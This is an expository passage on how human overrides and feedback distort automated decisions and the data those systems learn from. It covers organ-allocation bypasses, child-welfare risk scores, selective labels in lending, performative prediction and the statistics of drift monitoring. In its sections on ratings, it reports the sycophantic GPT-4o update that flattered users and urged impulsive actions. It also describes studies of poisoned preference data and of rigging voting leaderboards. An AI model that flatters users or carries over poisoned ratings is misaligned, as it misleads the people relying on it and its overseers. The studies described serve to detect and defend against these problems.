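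Some of these bypasses have honest explanations. A hospital that has accepted one risky kidney may not want a second from the same donor. One kidney may also have a damaged blood vessel or an unusual shape, which the national data do not record. Right kidneys made up 58% of those placed out of sequence. The split would be even if only the donor mattered, so something about the individual organ probably played a part.

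The study's larger limitation is that it includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot show how many would have gone unused without a bypass. Its main comparison also leaves out the 2,745 donors whose kidneys both went out of sequence. In 2024, those kidneys were of somewhat lower expected quality, and the argument about waste is more plausible for them. But they made up more than a third of all kidney bypasses that year and were the fastest-growing group.

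The evidence for livers is mixed. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that procurement organisations that skipped patients more often did not obtain more from their donors. Their skipping rates ranged from 2% to 39%, so a large benefit should have been visible. After adjustment, hospitals that took more livers out of sequence accepted more offers overall. That fits the claim that staff turn to willing hospitals, but it does not show that the livers would otherwise have gone unused.

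### When bypasses became rarer

If bypassing the ranking saves many kidneys, more kidneys should go unused when staff bypass it less often. A study by He and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the year that followed. The share of transplanted kidneys that were allocated out of sequence fell from 20.2% to 16.8%, while the share of recovered kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0%.

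This counts against the defence, but other things changed as well. On 31 October 2024 the network revised its *kidney donor profile index*, a scale from 0% to 100% on which a higher value means a shorter expected life for the kidney. The new formula dropped the donor's race and hepatitis C status, which moved some kidneys into better categories and changed which patients ranked highest for them. Organisations also recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys, and they may have left out the ones hardest to place.

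Among the best kidneys, with an index of 20% or less, the bypass rate fell from 8.0% to 5.6%, while the share that surgeons used stayed at about 97%. The bypasses that stopped had apparently not been saving many of those organs from going to waste. Among the worst kidneys, with an index above 85%, the bypass rate was 29.6% in the first year and 30.7% in the second, a difference that chance could explain. Bypassing is easiest to defend for these kidneys, since surgeons used only about a third of them even in the second year.

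The defence probably holds for some hard-to-place kidneys, but it does not explain why staff across the country came to abandon the normal order after trying 28 patients, when they had once tried nearly 400.

### From case reviews to published rates

Each month, the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that ran the system, used to help the network's standards committee review individual allocations and ask procurement organisations for explanations. *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the New York Times found the committee closed more than 99.5% of cases without action, often because it accepted that the organ would otherwise have gone to waste.

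The committee's reviews did lead to some notices of non-compliance. A letter from OPTN (2024) lists notices from between November 2019 and July 2023, each about a particular kidney, liver, heart or lung offer. But organisations were skipping patients for thousands of organs a year by then, so the expected penalty for a bypass, d · f in the operator's inequality, must have been close to zero.

HRSA's *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* announced the end of these reviews because HRSA had found that they did not lead to meaningful action against non-compliance. HRSA based this finding on research with the procurement organisations, which had an interest in answering fewer questions about their cases, but the committee's record of closed cases also supports it.

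By then HRSA had begun to press the network for changes to the whole system. After receiving a whistleblower's complaint in 2024, HRSA (2025) sent the network a directive on 21 February 2025. According to the reply from OPTN (2025), the directive required, among other things, a plan to improve the allocation rules and definitions and another to bring members into compliance. The network then agreed on a definition of allocation out of sequence that analysts could apply to the bypass codes. In June, HRSA (2025) warned that organisations would probably change their practices in response, and said the network should watch for violations the definition did not cover.

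In August 2025 HRSA opened a public dashboard that, according to its *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool*, anyone can use to see patterns by organisation and period. HRSA also produces a monthly report on each procurement organisation, which it does not publish because a small count could identify a patient. The report compares the organisation's bypass rate for each type of organ with the national median. It also shows which codes staff use, which hospitals receive the organs, and how many hospitals had an offer before the first bypass. An organisation that skips patients after two offers and always turns to the same hospital will look different from one that makes twenty offers and then sends organs to many hospitals.

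The report smooths the monthly rates so that one unusual month does not dominate. If x is this month's rate and s is last month's smoothed rate, the new smoothed rate is

0.2x + 0.8s

If an organisation's rate jumps from a steady 10% to a steady 30%, the smoothed line rises to 14% in the first month, 17.2% in the second and 19.8% in the third, which is still only about half of the increase. The report also plots the unsmoothed rates, which would show the jump immediately.

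A more serious weakness is that the reports compare each organisation's bypass rate with the national median, which can reveal outliers but not a general departure from the rules. HRSA recognises no exception for expedited placement, so the median is itself a rate of apparent non-compliance. An organisation whose bypass rate rose along with everyone else's would have stayed close to the median, and its report would have shown nothing unusual.

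### Whether the rate has fallen

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share out of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkerson | All organs | 2024 | About 18% |
| U.S. Digital Corps | All organs | 2024 | Nearly 20% |
| Becker's Hospital Review, from the dashboard | All organs | June 2025 | 15.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | Kidneys | 2024 | 22.6% |
| He and colleagues | Kidneys | November 2023 to October 2024 | 20.2% |
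| He and colleagues | Kidneys | November 2024 to October 2025 | 16.8% |

The two kidney studies differ mainly in their denominators. Yu and colleagues found 4,595 kidneys out of sequence and He and colleagues found 4,589, in periods that overlap by ten months. But the first figure is a share of about 20,300 transplants, and the second is a share of 22,762. Comparing 22.6% from one study with 16.8% from the other would suggest a much larger fall than either study supports.

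U.S. Digital Corps, a federal technology programme whose fellows helped build the dashboard, reports that rates have fallen since the dashboard's launch, but gives no figure. The dashboard can't be the only cause, because the rate for all organs was already down to 15.2% in June 2025, two months before the public could see the dashboard. The directive, the press coverage and the new kidney index had all come earlier.

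All of these rates also depend on the codes that staff enter. A lower rate may mean that staff skip fewer patients or that they record the same decisions differently. HRSA foresaw this in June 2025, and by the end of the year it had evidence that some of the underlying records were wrong.

### A "yes" that becomes a "no"

In October 2025 Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation, wrote to the network about a practice known as an open offer. HRSA met its staff and described the practice in a letter of 2 December 2025. A hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then decides to give it to another, whom it has named as a backup. The procurement organisation then typically changes the first patient's response in the computer system from "yes" to "no".

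HRSA (2025) objects that the altered record hides that the hospital accepted the organ for the first patient, that the backup patient never received an offer of his own, and that the hospital decided to move the organ from one to the other. Anyone who reads the record later will think the first patient's doctors turned the organ down.

HRSA then found other changes in the raw data that did not fit a normal allocation. Some responses of "yes" or "no" had later become bypasses, and some refusals had become acceptances. None of these changes appear in the final match-run data, which keep only the latest response for each patient. Similarly, the European bank's official records held only the last scoring trial. In both cases, someone had to look in another system to find the earlier entries.

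The altered responses also affect studies of bypassing. Yu and colleagues explain that in one form of open offer, hospitals enter refusals instead of the usual bypass codes for patients ranked above the eventual recipient. They may therefore have counted too few bypasses, and they cannot identify the missing ones from their data. A rise in open offers could lower the official bypass rate even if just as many patients were passed over.

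HRSA does not say how common the changes are, and it accepts that open offers are meant to make transplants run more smoothly. A surgeon who finds that the first patient has a fever may have good reason to operate on the second, and the wastage rule might well allow it. A false "no" hides that sound decision just as it would hide favouritism. HRSA asked the network to find out why staff record responses inaccurately and to propose changes to its policies, guidance or software, but it did not accuse anyone of fraud.

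### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Evidence from child protection shows why an overseer should not simply forbid overrides. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for calls to its child-welfare hotline. The score runs from 1 to 20 and uses administrative records to predict whether a child will later be the subject of another call or be removed from home. Call workers see it when they decide whether to investigate. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

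The county later discovered that the system had been entering zeros for some facts about families, such as past contact with public services, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The fault gave them something close to an experiment that no agency could ethically have run on purpose.

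Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those where the label was a mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. When a social worker then visited the family, more than half of the cases scored too low in this range led to services, against 15% of the rest, so the workers had found families who seemed to need help.

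The workers did not catch every error, and more than half of the cases with a mistaken label still led to an investigation. Except among the highest scores, the workers showed little sign of noticing that a score was too high. The county's own staff decided which families received services, so whether a family received them is not a fully independent check on the workers' judgement.

The workers could correct the score because they heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in a database that still held the correct facts. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the score was introduced would do as well.

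Hiring managers provide a contrasting example. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still pass over an applicant for one with a lower score. Those who appeared to do so more often, given similar applicants, made worse hires on average. Some may have known things the test missed, but on the whole their exceptions reflected bias or mistakes more than better knowledge.

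The managers had also met the people they chose, so having private information is not enough to make overrides good. The Allegheny study tested the call workers on cases where the score was known to be faulty, which is where human judgement can add most. The hiring study covers ordinary cases, in which the test was working as intended, so findings from either study are a poor guide to the situation in the other.

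### Workers who pay little attention to the score

A worker whose decision differs from a score may have disregarded the score rather than overridden it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing reports of abuse and neglect. The caseworkers took notice of very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When a score differed from their view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. The researchers found no principled resistance to algorithms.

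Their criticism has some merit. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, point out that the score in the county they studied did not account for what the caller had just reported. But people can also come up with a reasonable explanation after they have made a decision. An overseer reading a log of override reasons would find plenty of sensible remarks about context, but could not tell from them whether anyone had weighed the score.

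Haim and Vaithianathan measured the effect of a score on decisions directly. Because of a technical limitation, the county's screening teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon sessions. The researchers compared the two, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score made teams less likely to pursue low-risk reports, and more likely to choose a less intrusive assessment for those they did pursue. It had no such effect on high-risk reports. The effects were small and faded over time.

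The afternoon sessions show what teams decide without a score, so the difference between morning and afternoon decisions measures the score's influence. An override rate can't measure this, because a team that agrees with the score in 80% of cases might be following it or might reach the same answer in 80% of cases without looking. A score with a small influence can still be useful. Haim and Vaithianathan cite the randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* as evidence that a similar tool improved the accuracy of interventions and reduced the number of child injuries recorded by hospitals.

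### Reading an override rate

An override rate is most useful when it changes or when it differs between operators with similar cases. The increase in organ bypasses from about 1% to 18% showed that the ranking had much less influence on who received organs, though it did not prove that anyone was gaming the match run. Differences between operators are harder to interpret, because a procurement organisation surrounded by hospitals that turn down most kidneys has more reason to skip patients. HRSA's monthly reports therefore also list how readily nearby hospitals accept offers.

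The override rate does not show whether the overrides were good decisions. Suppose the invented lender lets its officers approve applicants who failed, and Anna and Ben each do so for five of their 100 applications a month, an override rate of 5%. Anna does it when she has seen a signed contract for a better job, and 5% of those borrowers default. Ben does it when he is short of his sales target, and 12% of those borrowers default. After a year each has made 60 such loans, and the lender would expect three defaults for Anna and about seven for Ben. Chance typically moves these totals by about two in either direction, so even after seeing the outcomes, the lender could easily mistake one officer for the other.

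A low override rate can also be misleading, as at the European bank, where it was zero. If an overseer reduces overrides without checking the inputs, operators may just enter false data instead.

Some overrides never produce an outcome to judge. If Ben turns away an applicant who passed, the lender never learns whether she would have repaid. Skipping patients for an organ creates a similar problem. The New York Times found that more than 1,200 people died over five years after getting near the top of a transplant list and being skipped. Doctors might have declined the organ for some of these patients anyway, but nobody asked the doctors, so the records can't show how many would have accepted.

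## How operators' decisions and ratings become the model's training data

Loan officers' decisions affect what a lender's next model can learn, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record. Operators also record many outcomes themselves, and in some systems people rate the model's output directly. These decisions, records and ratings change the next model even if every entry is true and nobody means to influence it.

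### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcomes are *selective* when the decision determines which of them anyone can observe. The technical literature calls this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have turned up at court, so the data for a risk model cover only released defendants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit, financial audits and policing.

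Tests of a model have the same gap as its training data. Studies cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* found that testing credit models on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of how accurate and fair they are for all applicants. A lender's model could do well in careful tests and still be wrong about the people the lender refuses.

### A band that looks safer than it is

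Suppose the invented lender lets its officers approve applicants in the fourth band, just below the cut-off, when they see a good reason. Of the 1,000 people in this band each month, 400 have good job prospects that the form doesn't record, and 5% of them would default. Of the other 600, 10% would default. If the lender approved the whole band, it would have 20 + 60 = 80 defaults, or 8%.

The officers hear about the applicants' prospects in conversation and approve 200 of the 400. Ten of these borrowers (5%) default. The modellers now see the same default rate in the fourth band as in the fifth, so they lower the cut-off to let in the whole band. They expect 50 defaults a month from it but get 80.

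The officers in this example did their job well, but the modellers reached the wrong conclusion because they did not know how the officers had chosen whom to approve. If officers short of their sales targets had instead approved 200 of the other 600 applicants, 20 would have defaulted, and the band would have looked riskier than it is. Officers who wanted a lower cut-off could produce the misleading 5% on purpose by approving only the safest applicants below the existing one, and their loan records would look the same as those of the honest officers.

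Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. Here, each approved applicant would stand in for similar applicants whom the officers rejected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two assumptions. The first is that among people with the same recorded data, approval is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption fails in the example because the officers chose applicants based on prospects that nobody recorded. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. It fails if the lender never lends to anyone in the bottom three bands, because there are then no borrowers in those bands to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*,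 argue that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-makers used only the recorded data.

Without such assumptions, the lender can only calculate a range. Ten of the 200 fourth-band borrowers defaulted. The 800 applicants the lender rejected might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the default rate for the whole band is somewhere between 1% and 81%.

### Lending to a few applicants at random

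The most direct remedy is to approve some of the rejected applicants by lottery. Of the 800 whom the officers reject each month, 70 would default, or 8.75%. If the central team draws 40 of them at random each month and lends to them, it will have 480 such loans after a year and should eventually see about 42 defaults. Chance typically moves that number by about six in either direction, so the estimate would probably fall between 7.5% and 10%. Combining 8.75% for the rejected applicants with 5% for the approved ones gives the right figure for the band:

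0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 8.75% = 8%

The method assumes that the lottery is random. The central team has to draw the names, because officers would probably pick the applicants they liked best, and the original bias would return. The lender must also offer these borrowers the same terms as others, since a higher interest rate could itself cause defaults. The result describes applicants from a year or more ago, who may differ from today's.

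The experiment also costs money. The lender would expect 24 defaults from 480 loans in the fifth band, so the experiment adds about 18 defaults. A bank may find that a reasonable price for knowing where to set its cut-off, but a court could hardly release defendants by lottery. A child protection agency could investigate a random sample of the calls it would normally set aside, but it would be sending social workers to families it had no particular reason to suspect.

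### Comparing strict and lenient officers

A lender that does not want a lottery can sometimes use differences between its officers instead. Suppose half are strict and approve 20% of their fourth-band applicants, while the lenient half approve 60%. Each half handles 6,000 such applicants a year. The strict officers make 1,200 loans, of which 60 default. The lenient officers make 3,600 loans, of which 240 default. The extra 2,400 loans brought 180 extra defaults, a rate of 7.5%. From this rate, the lender can learn something about applicants whom a strict officer would refuse.

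This works only if applicants are assigned to officers at random. If the strict officers work in poorer towns, the comparison can't separate the officers' effect from differences between their applicants. The lenient officers must also approve everyone the strict ones would have approved, plus others. Finally, the officer must affect repayment only through the decision to lend. An officer who phones borrowers before each payment is due would break that assumption.

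The comparison also gives no information about the 40% of applicants whom even the lenient officers refuse. In the example, 10% of them would default, but the lender cannot know that. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes the approach by treating the decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision but does not otherwise affect the outcome. It derives the assumptions under which such a comparison would give a model's exact error rate, and describes them as overly strong.

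De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using operators' agreement as evidence in cases that nearly all of them reject. If experienced hotline workers almost always set aside a certain kind of call, modellers could record those calls as low-risk without having seen an outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations where, as on a real child-maltreatment hotline, an outcome was available only if a worker passed the call on. The method did better than the alternatives except in a known failure case. But workers may agree because they share a prejudice, which would then enter the training data as fact. A lottery could expose such a prejudice, so even a small lottery is more useful than a large set of unanimous decisions.

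### Outcomes that operators write down

A default is fairly objective, but many models predict something that officials decide or discover. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses models that use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and child welfare models that predict placement in foster care. Re-arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, and placement depends on the judgement of the agency that uses the score.

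An operator can therefore change the next model by doing careless work. Suppose a welfare agency's model flags 100 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. A caseworker with a backlog examines half of them properly, finds ten frauds, and closes the rest as clean. The agency's records now show a fraud rate of 10% for these claims, so the next model will rate such claims at half their true risk. It may then flag fewer of them, which would reduce the caseworker's backlog. The records would be the same whether he meant to game the model or was just tired.

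Even accurately recorded outcomes can mislead if the operator's decision changed them. If social workers help a family and no further report arrives, the family may never have been at much risk, or the help may have worked. The modeller sees only what happened after the decision, not what would have happened otherwise. A model trained on these records could learn to give the lowest need ratings to the families who benefit most from help.

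### A model that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of *performative* predictions, which affect the outcomes they predict. In its lending example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data include the effects of the old model.

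Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that arise when an organisation uses that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts case z. Retraining chooses the next model to fit the data that the current one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A model is at a *stable point* if retraining it on D(θ), the data it produces, gives the same model again. A stable model is not necessarily the best one, which Perdomo and colleagues define as the model with the smallest average loss over its own D(θ).

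The paper shows this with a biased coin, which also works as a simple lending example. A lender has two equally large groups of borrowers, a risky one (X = 1) and a safe one (X = −1), and predicts whether each borrower will pay late. It charges more interest when it predicts a late payment, and the interest makes late payment more likely. The prediction is

½ + θX

and the true probability of a late payment is

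½ + μX + εθX

Here μ is the real difference between the groups, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.25. Before the lender uses any model, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group pay late. The first model fits these figures exactly, with θ = 0.2. Once the lender sets interest rates by it, late payment in the risky group rises to 75%. Retraining raises θ to 0.25, late payment rises to 76.25%, and so on. The process settles at

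θ = μ / (1 − ε) ≈ 0.267

The model now predicts that 76.7% of the risky group will pay late, and 76.7% do. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated, but its use has raised late payment in that group from 70% to 76.7% and lowered it in the safe group. A central team that only compared predictions with outcomes would find no fault. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024), a paper on detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions, also notes that a stable model appears optimal on the data that results from its use.

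The stable model is not the most accurate one either. That is the model with

θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.4

The more accurate model predicts that 90% of the risky group will pay late, and 80% do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179), because the higher interest rates have made borrowers' behaviour easier to predict. Few lenders would want to gain accuracy this way. In this example both models are worse for risky borrowers than having no model, so neither stability nor accuracy is enough to make a model good.

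### When repeated retraining settles down

In the lending example, each round of retraining brings the model four times closer to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if

ε < γ / β

In the general result, ε limits how far the data can move when the organisation changes its model by a given amount. γ describes how sharply the loss rises away from the best-fitting model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. Each refit multiplies the distance between two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), explains the condition as requiring that each refit's gain on the existing data outweigh the shift in the data that the refitted model causes.

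Retraining may alternate between opposite predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 whenever it predicts less. A tax agency could face a similar problem. Suppose its model predicts fraud in the building trade, so the agency sends auditors and builders stop cheating. The next model, trained on a year of honest returns, predicts no fraud, so the agency withdraws the auditors and the cheating resumes.

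Under similar conditions, the distance between a stable model and the most accurate one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. This bound is reassuring for an organisation whose model has little influence on outcomes, but much less so for one whose model determines who gets credit.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence if any one of its assumptions fails. Neural networks generally violate the assumption about the shape of the loss, though retraining them may still converge. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In Colombia, the poverty formula stayed the same but the scores changed because officials had learned how it worked. Operators who are still learning to game a model can keep changing its data even if the modellers don't change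 the model.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Some models learn from people's opinions of their output as well as from outcomes. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong, and the next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

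OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several *reward signals* score each response for qualities such as correctness and safety. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

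A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. OpenAI has not said how much weight the new signal had.

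Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users were gaming the model. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a flattering reply is honestly reporting that they liked it, but people may like a reply that is bad for them. OpenAI said in its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, measuring their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how they used the product. The new training signal rewarded much the same things, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it.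 It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison with a version trained without the user ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but the explanation does not show how much.

### Biased and poisoned ratings

Developers also hire people, often called annotators, to compare a model's answers, and annotators can influence the model as operators can. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) examines a method in which a small model learns from human judgements and then labels the data for a larger one. The method tolerated mildly noisy or unbalanced judgements, but when the human data were heavily biased or deliberately poisoned, the small model passed the bias on to the larger one.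 Overseers who checked only the larger model's training data would find machine-written labels, and would have to check the small model's training data to trace the people responsible.

If developers know who gave each rating, they can try to estimate each person's bias and remove it. *BA-DPO* (2026) does this, but someone must first specify which features of an answer count as bias and which as quality, because the ratings alone do not distinguish the two. If all the annotators prefer long answers to the same degree, they may share a bias toward length, or long answers may be better. The paper recommends treating the estimate of each annotator's bias as personal data.

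Human feedback can change a model's decisions without any retraining. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) studied language models that classify a post as hateful or not, then classify it again after an annotator objects. Across 16 comparisons on two models, objections arguing for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 26% on average, while those arguing for the right answer raised it by about 15%. In most settings, annotators could more easily get a model to label a harmless post as hateful than the reverse. Telling the models to ignore objections would prevent the loss of accuracy, but it would also prevent annotators from correcting mistakes.

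### Rankings decided by public votes

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A statistical formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores. If two models have scores a and b, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

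Developers use these rankings to evaluate and design their models, and a high ranking brings publicity and customers, so some people have reason to interfere with the votes.

Simulations suggest that relatively few votes can change a model's rank. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which used records of about 1.7 million votes, 381 extra votes lifted a model from 129th place to 125th. Moving one from fifth place to first took 3,127. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 votes. Each kind could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination raised one by 45. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so LMArena's main ranking, with more than five million, should be much harder to move. For ethical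 reasons, the researchers did not try their methods on a live ranking.

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody interferes with it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first on Chatbot Arena. The two were chosen for their influence, and removing two at random would almost certainly have had no effect. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the voters were careless, mischievous or really preferred the weaker model's answer. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, 92 of 3,355 votes had to be removed to change the winner. The paper suggests that the experts and the better questions explain the difference.

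*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes that when a website claims one model beats another, it also publish how many corrupted votes the claim can withstand. Suppose a model has won 5,500 of 10,000 votes against a rival. If 1,000 of those wins were forged, the honest votes would be evenly split, so the claim can withstand at most about 1,000 forged votes, or about 500 if someone switched existing votes instead of adding new ones. The published number is smaller than these limits because it also allows for chance. In tests on 1.8 million real votes, claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When Khosravi and Huo tested all pairs of models together, however, the data did not support ranking one version of GPT-4o above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ordinary confidence intervals, which assume that every vote is genuine, supported false rankings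 after a few hundred rigged votes.

Other defences make manipulation more expensive. A website can require voters to log in, limit how often they vote and make them pass a test that is hard for automated programs. Chatbot Arena had already adopted some of these measures. The site can also compare each person's votes with those of ordinary users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* makes this comparison with a statistical test that would wrongly flag about 1% of honest voters. That would be about 1,000 people out of 100,000, many of them probably with unusual but sincere tastes, so a flag is a better reason to investigate a voter than to delete their votes. None of these measures would stop a well-funded attacker who hired enough real people.

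Fleisig and colleagues suggest changes to how the ranking is calculated. Grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight would prevent a large number of questions on one subject from deciding the ranking. When wins by weak models were given less weight, the most anyone could gain by entering additional models fell from 15 places to 8, though the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

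Votes can also change because voters' standards change. Many models on Chatbot Arena are fixed versions that the public has judged for months without knowing their names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses these votes to study people's standards and finds that they have risen. An answer that satisfied people last year may disappoint them now, even though the model is the same. When a model's ratings fall, its developer therefore has to consider voters' expectations as well as the model and possible vote rigging.

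## Measuring whether the model still fits reality

A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether its borrowers repay, but it can immediately compare this month's applicants with earlier ones. Banks use such comparisons to at least partly check a scorecard before outcomes are known, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). The comparison can reveal input drift but not relationship drift, which shows only when borrowers default.

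### The population stability index

The usual measure in banking is the *population stability index* (PSI). It sums up how far the share of cases in each score band has moved from a reference share, normally the share in the data the modellers used to build the model. If a is a band's current share and e its reference share,

PSI = the sum over all bands of (a − e) · ln(a / e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band whose share has not changed adds zero, and any other band adds a positive amount, because a − e and ln(a / e) have the same sign. A gain in one band therefore cannot cancel a loss in another.

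When the invented lender built its model, each of the ten bands held 10% of applications. Suppose riskier people now apply, and bands one (the riskiest) to ten hold 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6%. Band one adds 0.04 × ln(1.4), or about 0.013, to the total. Band ten's share also changed by four percentage points, but it adds 0.020 because a fall from 10% to 6% is a larger proportional change. The total for all ten bands is about 0.063.

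By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. Under this rule the lender doesn't have to act, even though 50% of its applications now fail the cut-off, up from 40% when it built the model, which means it turns away 1,000 more people a month.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis, who also coined the index's name. Lewis gave them in an example and did not derive them from a statistical test.

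### Why sample size matters

Even if nothing has changed, chance makes the PSI positive. Let n be the number of current cases and B the number of bands. If the reference shares are known exactly and the population has not changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has a mean of B − 1, so the PSI averages about (B − 1) / n. With ten bands, that is 0.09 for 100 cases and 0.0009 for 10,000.

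A PSI of 0.063 would therefore be unremarkable in a branch with 100 applications. For the lender's 10,000 applications, n × PSI is about 626. By chance alone, it would exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time, so the applicants have certainly changed.

Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, point out that banks use the customary thresholds without reference to the error rates they produce. The paper's critical values allow for sampling error in the reference shares too. If both samples contain 10,000 cases, this doubles the 5% critical value for the PSI from 0.0017 to 0.0034, still far below 0.063.

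Potgieter and colleagues simulated an unchanged population divided into ten equally common bands. In samples of 50 cases, the PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time, so a bank that follows the custom of rebuilding at 0.25 would often rebuild a sound model. In samples of 200 or more, it practically never did. They also simulated a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1. The PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect the shift. That seems harsh, because a large sample correctly gives a PSI near 0.1, and the custom would then call for an investigation.

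Their examples from a large South African financial company are more convincing. One portfolio had 50 borrowers in five risk categories, with ten expected in each. When the counts were 3, 8, 12, 13 and 14, the PSI was 0.227. Moving one borrower from the first category to the second raised it to 0.310, past the threshold for rebuilding the model. Another portfolio had 10,000 borrowers, with 500 expected in each of 20 categories. Two categories had shrunk to 150 and 170, but the PSI was only 0.106, barely enough to prompt an investigation.

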